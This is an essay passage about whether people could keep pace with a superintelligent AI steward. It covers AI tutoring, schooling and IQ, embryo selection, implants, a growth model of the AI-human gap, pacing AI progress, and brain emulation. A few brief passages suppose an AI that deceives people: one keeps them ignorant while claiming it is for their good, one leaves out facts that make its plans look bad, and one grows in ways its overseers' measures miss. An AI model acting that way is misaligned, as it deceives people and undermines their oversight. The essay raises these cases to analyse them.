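A tutor can please a student and still leave her worse off. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor who walks a student through one coding problem after another, until he realizes that she is only learning to rely on him. They argue that the best collaborators know when not to help. If the student came to learn programming, finished code is of little use to her, and a mentor who cares about her will make her try first. Yudkowsky complained that the Culture's Minds don't hold back their help in this way.

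Withholding an answer is kind only if the person came to learn. If Ruth, the retired bus driver, asks how many of her heart pills she can safely take, she needs a number rather than a guiding question. She is also an adult who can decide for herself which skills she wants. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a method that respects that choice better than a refusal does. All participants could get a complete solution by asking for it, but some received feedback that prompted them to think about how they were using the assistant. Those who received the feedback asked for fewer complete solutions and did better afterwards without help. Offering people a reward had neither effect. A steward could treat adults much as autonomy-supportive parents treat their children.

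AI models have often given away answers even when people asked them not to. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests from users, typically students, who wanted guidance on a question without being told the answer. Another AI marked each reply out of ten, taking off seven points for giving the answer away and four for failing to ask guiding questions. The average score was 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62%, and GPT-5 scored about 43%. The typical reply explained the method step by step and then stated the answer.

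Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a single reply is little evidence of how a model would teach over a whole term. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that more capable models did not consistently support people's agency better. They suggest that developers may have trained the models to answer questions correctly, which is a different skill from teaching. A superintelligence could likewise know everything about fractions and still teach them poorly, unless its builders or its own values made it care whether people learned.

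A keeper might also withhold answers to keep people ignorant, and tell them it was for their own good. People could check by regularly working without the AI, as the students in these trials did in their exams. If they could do more on their own each year, the AI would at least be teaching them, whatever its reasons.

### Schooling, intelligence and transfer

All these trials tested people on roughly what they had just studied. To share control of a civilization, people would need to judge many things they had never been taught, so it matters whether education makes people more intelligent in general.

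Education seems to raise scores on intelligence tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an additional year of education adds one to five IQ points. Bright people tend to stay in school longer, so the researchers relied on studies that could separate this tendency from the effect of schooling. Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.

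The gains seem to shrink as people get older. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) gives estimates of 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for another year of basic education and 1.2 for another year of higher education. It argues that the last figure is too high. Studies of higher education compare people who had the same score on an earlier test, but no test is perfectly accurate. Among people with the same score, those who are actually brighter are more likely to go to university, so their higher scores on a later test are mistaken for an effect of university.

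Even under generous assumptions, more education would not raise people's IQ very far. If each of ten more years of education added two IQ points, which nobody has shown, a person with an average IQ of 100 would reach 120. About one person in eleven is already above that.

A higher test score may not mean greater general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten more tests at 70. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern across the ten tests suggested that they had gained particular skills rather than the general ability that all the tests draw on. A review, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, also concludes that schools mainly teach specific knowledge and procedures, though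 it allows that years of demanding mental work might improve memory and reasoning too.

Skills that people train hard often fail to transfer to other tasks. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He began with seven digits and reached 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many of the digits as running times. This did not help him with letters, and he could repeat only about six when the researchers tested him on them.

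What pupils learn from AI tutoring may transfer a little better than this to similar problems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 British secondary pupils. Those who had maths help from an AI, with human tutors supervising its messages, were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those whom human tutors had helped directly, but this was still school maths. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, found little evidence on whether what people learn transfers to other problems or lasts.

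### How far education could take people

Education could bring many people to threshold competence on particular questions. If an AI advised the residents of a coastal city to move inland, they could learn how flood forecasts work and how they usually go wrong, much as the members of Ireland's assembly learned enough medicine and law to discuss abortion. At seven cents a session, giving all 300,000 residents an hour of tutoring would cost about $20,000.

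But knowing about floods would not help them much in judging the AI's plans for vaccines or banking. If skills transfer badly, people have to study for each new question, and a superintelligence could raise questions much faster than anyone could study them. People would have to divide up the subjects and trust each other's judgment. They would also need teachers other than the AI whose plans they were judging, because it could leave out whatever made its plans look bad. And if some of its reasoning was beyond any human mind, as Rost thinks possible, no amount of teaching would enable people to check that reasoning.

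People don't need to be educated before they share authority, as Jenny Hatch's case shows. The residents could have a vote on the move before their first lesson, though lessons would help them use it well.

Nothing in this evidence suggests that education could make humans as capable as a superintelligence. Standard deviations and IQ points compare people with other people. Even Bloom's gain of two standard deviations would only raise an average pupil to the level of the top few per cent of her classmates, well short of the best humans, let alone a superintelligence. Lessons also wouldn't let her think as fast as a machine.

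A superintelligent tutor might teach much better than any tutor so far, but some evidence suggests that the learner limits how much a better tutor can help. In VanLehn's review, human tutors did hardly better than fairly simple software. In Northcutt and colleagues' trial, people learned about as much from Gemini 3.5 Flash as from GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost twenty times more. However, an hour of tutoring is a short time to see a difference, and nobody has yet had a superb tutor for fifty years.

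Northcutt and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They suggest that better teaching technology could make people more capable, and that more capable people could then use and improve the technology, a process they call "recursive human self-improvement". For this to work, the technology must improve people, those people must use it better, and their better use must produce consistent further gains. The trial tested only the first requirement. The last is the hardest, because the process could repeat forever and still produce only limited gains. If each round added half as much as the one before, all the rounds together would add only twice as much as the first.

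## Biological enhancement and the race with self-improving AI

If a learner's brain limits what better teaching can do for her, a steward might try to improve the brain. Drugs, genetic methods and implants are all meant to do this, and companies already sell some of them. Their effects so far are small. Even if the effects become much larger, people could still fall behind AI, because an AI can improve itself over the same years.

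### Drugs

Stimulants are the easiest enhancement to study because researchers can test their effects within hours. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, by about 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. Structured human tutoring improves pupils' performance more than any of these drugs.

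Stimulants may make people worse at harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested the same three drugs on 40 people, who had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. People tried harder on the drugs but chose worse moves. People who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

Cognitive uplift has to last, so an effect that wears off by evening doesn't count. A pill might help someone sit through a long lesson on flood forecasts, and she would keep what she learned, but the next day her brain would work no better than before.

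### Choosing among embryos

Couples who have in vitro fertilization (IVF) often end up with several embryos and have to choose which to implant. A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, so parents could pick the embryo with the highest score. The average gain follows from a short formula:

average gain = lead of the best embryo × spread of predicted IQ among the embryos

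Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points if a genetic score could capture the relevant differences perfectly. Under that assumption, the standard deviation among the embryos is about 7.5 points, and the best of ten typically exceeds the average by 1.54 standard deviations. Choosing from a hundred embryos would gain 18.8 points and choosing from a thousand 24.3, so each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before. The physicist Stephen Hsu was more optimistic, estimating in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that parents choosing among ten or so embryos could gain 15 points, or one standard deviation in the general population.

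Real polygenic scores miss much of the genetic influence on intelligence, so their predictions differ less from embryo to embryo. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could gain at most 9 IQ points using common genetic variants, and about 3 using the best score then available. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points.

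The American company Nucleus Genomics now claims much more. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company calculated in September 2026 that the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Parents who did not select would get an average embryo, so the expected gain from selection is half that, about 7.2 points. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and the model explained about 19% of the variation in their cognitive ability. Hsu had thought that scores might explain 60% or 70% of the variation in the population within a decade or so.

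Comparing siblings is a stricter test of a polygenic score than comparing strangers, because strangers with high scores often also had parents who gave them advantages at home, and the score's apparent effect includes the effect of those advantages. Emily Merchant, in a UC Davis article, cites a score for years of education that explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) found that a new score does predict differences between siblings, though the effect was about a third weaker in African Americans. Part of how that score was built is a commercial secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

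Nobody has yet followed children chosen in this way to see how clever they become. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims because its evidence did not show that it could identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinical use. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) points out that scientists are divided.

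If Nucleus is right, predictions have become more than twice as useful in ten years, but choosing the best of ten embryos could add only about four more IQ points before reaching Shulman and Bostrom's ideal. A gain of 7 points would lift an average child above about 68% of her generation. It would do nothing for people already born, such as Ruth, the retired bus driver, and a child conceived today will not help govern anything for about twenty years.

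### Larger genetic changes

Parents can choose only among the embryos they have, but breeders can change a trait much more by selecting over many generations. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) describes an experiment on maize that began in the 1890s and has run for more than 100 generations. The strains selected for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Intelligence also depends on a very large number of genetic variants, so repeated selection may be able to change it a lot too.

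Human generations are too long for selective breeding to be practical, and few people would agree to it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, so that several generations could pass in a laboratory before anyone was born. On their idealized assumptions, ten rounds of selecting the best of ten embryos might add up to 130 IQ points. They expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and thought stem-cell methods could make the changes very large.

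Editing genes directly would not depend on finding a lucky combination. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had targeted a single gene, whereas a large change in intelligence would require hundreds of edits or more. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimates that germline engineering, which changes the genes a child starts life with, could add about 50 IQ points. His estimate assumes a genome whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average. Current scores explain a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about one third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by a little over three, or about 50 points.

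This extrapolates a long way. No one has ever had such a score, and variants that each help a little might not keep adding up. An embryo also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop normally, and nobody knows how to restore those marks reliably in an engineered cell. If everything worked, an average child would have an IQ of about 150. Roughly one person in 2,300 already does, so the child would be exceptional but well within the present human range.

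Editing adult brain cells is the only genetic method that might help Ruth. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many cells would never receive the edits, the editing tools damage DNA, and some of the genes act only in childhood.

### Implants

Brain implants could help adults without anyone having to understand the genetics of intelligence. So far they have mostly restored abilities that people had lost. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. In 2024 its first user, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, used it to control a cursor at about 8 bits per second. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer talk clearly at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

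The implant helped Arbaugh enormously, but it would slow a healthy person down. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about getting information into the brain. Screens already work well for this because the visual system is good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores those.

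Benson-Tilsen suggests using implants to add connections between distant parts of one brain, or between two brains, and letting the neurons learn to use them. Today's implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace a hundredfold increase would take about 46 years, though well-funded companies may be faster.

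### A target that moves

Even if biological enhancement made people much cleverer by 2070, they would only be catching up with the AI of the 2020s. AI would have had the same decades to improve, and each improvement might have helped it make the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore answer the question in their supplement's title with a flat no. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody would manage to build one before the car, even with a twenty-year head start. Brain research might also speed up AI development, because if scientists partly understood how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers could perhaps use the discovery before surgeons could. Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to pursue enhancement, because smarter people might find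 a way out of the danger, but they think it is no substitute for halting AI research.

AI progress seems to be speeding up. OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models, before any training to act as assistants, predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. The figures are given as log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

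This does not mean that AI is becoming cleverer seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training greatly improved the models. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage for two years and then got the gains from the delayed research all at once. If so, part of the sudden drop is catching up and may not continue. Two broader indexes of capability show no such break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which the perplexity figures do not measure.

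Other evidence of acceleration doesn't depend on OpenAI's code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models this length has doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during a pregnancy.

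Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. People have no comparable way to improve themselves yet. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who expects self-reinforcing biological enhancement only in the last decades of the century.

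### A simple model of the gap

How much this matters depends on what people are trying to reach, and a small model makes the difference clear. Let H be human ability and A the AI's. Treating ability as a single number is a fiction, and nobody knows what "ten times as able" would mean in practice, but the fiction is enough to show how growth rates interact. If H grows at a rate h and A at a rate a, then after t years:

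A/H = (starting ratio) × e^((a − h)t)

The ratio shrinks only if h is greater than a. In a hypothetical case, people start at 1, the AI starts at 10, and anyone at 5 has threshold competence.

In the case of independent growth, people improve by 3% a year and the AI by 10%. People reach 5 after about 54 years, but by then the AI is at about 2,100 and its lead has grown from 10 times to about 430 times. People have met the goal of threshold competence but are further than ever from capability parity. To reach parity, they would have to grow faster than the AI. If the AI grew by 1% a year instead of 10%, people growing by 3% would catch up after about 115 years.

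If the AI's help raises human growth to a steady 8% a year, people reach the threshold in 20 years instead of 54, although the AI's lead still widens slightly. The help might also improve as the AI does. If human growth starts at 3% a year and rises in proportion to A, the AI's lead peaks at about 17 times after 12 years, then shrinks, and people catch up after 29 years. By then, human ability would be growing by about 55% a year, which is implausibly fast for a living brain.

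An AI that clever would presumably speed up its own research too. If both growth rates rise in proportion to A, people reach the threshold in just under ten years, but the AI is again about 430 times as able by then. Speeding both sides up by the same factor gets people to the threshold sooner without changing the AI's lead when they reach it. In this version, the equations also give infinite ability at year ten, so something would have to slow the growth before then. Economists and AI researchers still disagree about whether the feedback is strong enough to start this kind of growth.

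In the last case, useful intelligence has a ceiling, beyond which being cleverer no longer helps anyone do anything better. In noughts and crosses, for example, no amount of intelligence improves on perfect play. If the ceiling is 1,000 and growth is otherwise independent, the AI reaches it after 46 years, when people are at about 4. People keep improving and reach it after 230 years. A ceiling that applied only to human brains would be much worse for people. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* points out that brains cannot get much bigger and that the gene pool contains a limited number of variants that raise intelligence. If those limits stopped people at 4, they would never reach the threshold. They might then have to leave biology behind, for instance by uploading.

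| Assumption | Years until people reach the threshold | AI's lead at that point | Years until people draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent growth | 54 | 430 times | Never |
| Steady help from the AI | 20 | 15 times | Never |
| Help that improves with the AI | 19 | 13 times | 29 |
| Both growth rates rise with the AI's ability | Just under 10 | 430 times | Never |
| Ceiling of 1,000 for everyone | 54 | 200 times | 230 |
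| Ceiling of 4 for people only | Never | – | Never |

The threshold may also rise, because a more capable AI may propose things that are harder to understand. If the ability needed to check its decisions rose by 1% a year, people whose ability grew by 3% a year would need about 80 years to catch up. If it rose by more than 3% a year, they never would. Some decisions probably don't get harder to check. For example, whether to abandon a coastal city will depend on the sea level and the value of the harbour, however capable the AI is. But deciding what to build around a distant star might get harder every year.

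### The AI's pace as a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares said only that enhancement could not keep up with "unrestrained AI progress". In 1908 Henry Ford had no reason to slow his cars down for horses, and his engineers were not trying to make horses faster. A steward could do both, because it can choose how fast it grows and how much of its effort goes into helping people grow. The moving-target argument therefore does not show that a superintelligence that wanted people to catch up would fail to bring that about.

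Suppose that if a steward put all its effort into itself, it would grow at 10% a year and people at 3%, and that if it put all its effort into people, it would not grow and they would grow at 8%. If both growth rates change linearly between these extremes, the gap starts to close when the steward devotes just under half its effort to people. They would catch up after about 460 years if it devoted exactly half its effort to them, and after 29 years if it devoted all of it.

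A complete stop might be a mistake, though. In the case where help improves with the AI, people catch up after 29 years if the AI keeps growing, but after 77 years if it freezes itself at the start, because its help then never improves. The AI would do better to keep growing while people still lack knowledge that a cleverer AI could discover, such as how to restore the chemical marks on an engineered cell. Once the delay comes from the twenty years children take to grow up, more intelligence would help much less, and the AI could stop growing.

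A steward could also tie its growth to how well people understand it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something similar for today's companies, which would set common limits based partly on the perplexity measure and promise not to pass each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. An AI could therefore become much more capable without passing the limit. People living under a superintelligence would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they would need to know that it wasn't improving itself in ways they weren't measuring.

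### Rivals and the cost of waiting

A steward with rivals is less free to stop growing and wait for people to catch up. If it stops at 10 while a rival at 5 keeps growing by 10% a year, the rival overtakes it in about seven years, long before a child conceived on the day it stopped has finished school. If the rival doesn't care about people, the steward will have harmed the people it was waiting for by stopping.

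AI companies already face this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people in the loop. But he rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that the process might take six more generations of models, which would make the total wait twelve weeks. That may be useful for safety tests, but it is far too short for humans to enhance themselves biologically.

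A superintelligence that already held most of the power would be in a better position than Anthropic. It could stop anyone from building a rival, as Tegmark's gatekeeper does, but it would then have to police the world's computers for as long as people needed to grow. It could agree with other AIs to slow down together, if each could check that the others were complying. Or it could grow just fast enough to stay ahead of its rivals. People would then never equal it, but they could still reach a fixed threshold of competence, so rivals are a much bigger obstacle to parity than to competence.

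Waiting has a downside even without rivals. About 60 million people die every year, and a more capable AI might find cures sooner. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. While it waited, a steward could still use its existing abilities to treat people and do research. The loss would be whatever only a more capable AI could have achieved, and nobody can know in advance how much that is.

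Slower progress also has advantages for the people living through it. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* argues that people would have more time to think about each step, laws and institutions could keep up, and unenhanced people would have longer before they were no longer needed. On this view, a steward should want slow growth even if nobody were trying to catch up.

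However, the benefits and harms would fall on different people. If the steward relied on genetic methods that work only before birth, the growth would go to children not yet conceived, while some people like Ruth would die waiting for a cure. If the steward held back for the sake of human growth, she would bear part of the burden of someone else's growth, so it ought at least to ask her first.

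## Whole brain emulation

However well biological enhancement worked, people would still have brains that learn slowly, wear out and have to fit inside a skull. Uploading might remove these limits. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. It could run on the same kind of hardware as the AI and think faster whenever the hardware improved. Its operators could also copy it, back it up and edit it. Many people therefore consider it the most promising way for humans to match the AI's capabilities. It might also help adults like Ruth, the retired bus driver, who are too old for most genetic methods.

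Emulation may also require less understanding than other kinds of enhancement. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that researchers could reproduce a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, though they would need to know what its parts are, how the parts connect and how each responds to its neighbours.

A program that only sounded like Ruth would not be enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it was gone.

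### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, researchers would scan a brain, turn the images into a database of neurons and their connections, and run the result on a computer with a simulated body and surroundings.

The scan would probably kill the patient or have to wait until she died. Today's best method is electron microscopy, in which technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. The pictures show the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another, but very little of the chemistry that determines what each synapse does. A newer method swells the tissue so that light microscopes can show fine detail and protein labels together. So far, researchers have imaged whole mouse brains this way only at lower resolution.

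Part of interpreting the images is tracing each neuron through thousands of slices. AI now does most of this, and the latest methods make about a tenth as many important errors as earlier ones. Working out how a neuron behaves from its appearance is much harder. Researchers could learn to do this by recording a living brain and then mapping the same brain after death, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts have recorded about half the neurons of a tiny worm and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain.

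Emulation may be impossible unless the simulation can leave out some of the brain's detail. A programmer can reproduce an old computer's behaviour without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because the currents affect the results only through the ones and zeros they represent. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that an emulation would have to model at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Scientists still don't know how much detail is needed. Most current models leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and many leave out the changes in synapses that store memories.

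### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986 after 15 years of work. Forty years later, the best models crawl realistically and react to simple cues, but none reproduces everything the worm does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

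The adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a large collaboration published its full wiring diagram in 2024. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simple model in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they pass a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

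In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's stated aim as "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted the project with earlier ones that used machine learning instead of brain data. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, says the chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The claim drew millions of views.

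Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It explains that the team connected Shiu's model to an existing virtual body. Separate controllers, which the body's designers had trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking. The team chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals would steer these controllers. What the fly saw had little effect on what it did, and it could hardly learn.

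Minnick and colleagues provide better evidence of what wiring alone can do. They put an untrained model of 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord in a virtual body, which reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections while keeping the number of connections each neuron had, so its success depended heavily on the particular wiring. However, the researchers wrote the rule for which way to turn, and the wiring determined only how attractive the smell was.

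The simulated fly also learned incorrectly until the researchers adjusted the model. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of the cells that store memories of smells respond to any one odour. In the model, 68% did, and many fired with no odour at all. A punishment signal therefore made the simulated fly avoid a smell even if that smell was absent during the punishment. It learned properly once the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They could make this correction because other scientists had measured how real flies respond, and nobody has such complete measurements of a human brain.

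None of these projects copied an individual fly's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, and then checking whether the emulation remembered the training. Ruth would want that experiment to succeed in an animal larger than a fly before she volunteered.

### Mice and people

In 2025 scientists published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The map covers about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. That November a separate team simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation used databases of cell types and connections, so it did not copy any particular mouse, although the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, called it a virtual copy of a mouse cortex. GeekWire reported that the simulation ran up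 to 32 times slower than a living brain and could not rewire itself. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, warned that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate.

Simulations have now reached the size of a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, in *CerebroSim*. They estimated from brain scans how densely different regions connect, and filled in the individual synapses at random. To save computer memory, the program can discard a synapse and recreate it from the same random numbers when needed. This works only because the synapses never change and hold nobody's memories, so an emulation of Ruth would have to store every one of her synapses.

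More ambitious projects are under way. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and casts considerable doubt on that timeline. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes that it is unclear whether this is useful or feasible. A model trained to predict brain activity might also be more like the diary program than like an emulation.

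### Scaling up to a human brain

The largest detailed map of human brain tissue also covers about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A whole human brain is about 1.4 million times larger. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points, so at two bytes per point the whole brain would take up about 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods might reduce this to about 22 million terabytes.

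Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger than a young fish's. The cost per neuron would have to fall 8,600-fold to bring the total down to $1 billion. If it kept falling at the average rate since 1986, this would take about 70 years.

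The computing power needed depends mainly on how much of the brain's detail the emulation must include. The table combines Sandberg and Bostrom's rough estimates with LineShine's theoretical top speed of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Detail in the emulation | Operations per second | LineShines needed at normal speed | LineShines needed at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 0.4 | 370 |
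| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 3,700 | 3.7 million |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 3.7 million | 3.7 billion |

These figures are optimistic, because brain simulations spend most of their time moving data. Feng and colleagues' program ran at only about 1% of its processors' top speed. At that efficiency, even the simplest emulation would need more than 30 LineShines to keep up with a living brain.

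Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical activity within neurons was enough. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated a significant chance of it before 2064 if it is feasible at all. Both forecasts were for research done by humans. A superintelligence could probably do the research much faster and could also design better computers, though it might still have to wait for experiments on living animals.

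### What a thousandfold speed-up would add

Suppose a steward emulates Ruth and runs her a thousand times faster than a living brain. Her city has a week to decide whether to move inland, which she would experience as about 19 years. She could learn the mathematics behind flood forecasts, read every study of earlier relocations and check the AI's plan line by line. The extra time would greatly help her keep up with the questions a superintelligence raised.

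Running Ruth's emulated brain a thousand times faster would not make the sea rise any faster. If engineers needed a year to test a flood barrier, she would experience a thousand years of waiting for the result. A ten-minute conversation with a friend who still had a biological brain would feel to her like a week.

Ruth would also still have a human mind. If an argument required her to hold fifty ideas in mind at once and she could manage only five, she would be unable to follow it even if she thought a thousand times faster. The novelist Vernor Vinge made this point in a 1993 essay by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because people can write things down and invent notation, which dogs cannot. Nobody knows how far one person could get this way in a thousand years.

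Speed also would not close the gap with an AI that can use the same computers. The AI would probably get more thinking out of each chip, because Ruth's emulation would have to spend most of its computing power imitating cells. And if the AI kept improving its design while hers stayed the same, its lead would grow again, as in the growth model.

### Copies and edits

Copying would let Ruth study many subjects at once. She could send one copy to learn about vaccines, another about banking and a third about flood defences. After twenty years of study they would have different memories and perhaps different opinions, and nobody knows how to merge them into one person. They would also share any blind spots Ruth had at the start, so approval of the AI's plan by a thousand copies would be much weaker evidence than approval by a thousand different people.

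To equal the AI, Ruth would probably have to change how her mind works. Emulation would make changes easier to try, since an engineer could add connections without surgery and restore a backup if something went wrong. But a researcher who has copied a brain without understanding it doesn't know which changes would improve it. The fly model suggests how unpredictable the effects could be. After Minnick and colleagues removed a random fifth of its neurons, the fly still found most of the food, but when they removed the 1% with the most synapses, its legs almost stopped working and it found none.

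Trial and error might eventually produce improvements. But if emulations are conscious, someone would experience each failed trial, and restoring the backup would not undo that experience. A superintelligence might understand brains well enough to avoid most of these failures. People would then depend on it for the knowledge behind every improvement, and they would find it hard to check what else it had changed. Whether Ruth would survive being scanned, copied or altered is a separate question, about personal identity.

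### Who runs the machine

An emulated person would have more to lose in a quarrel with the AI than a man whose AI-maintained implant improves his reasoning, since he could lose that improvement but she could be deleted. Whoever runs her hardware could also pause her, slow her down, read her memories or secretly run a second copy of her. She could not meet her own basic needs or physically leave. Even if she owned a computer powerful enough to run her, she would still need electricity, repairs and someone to guard it.

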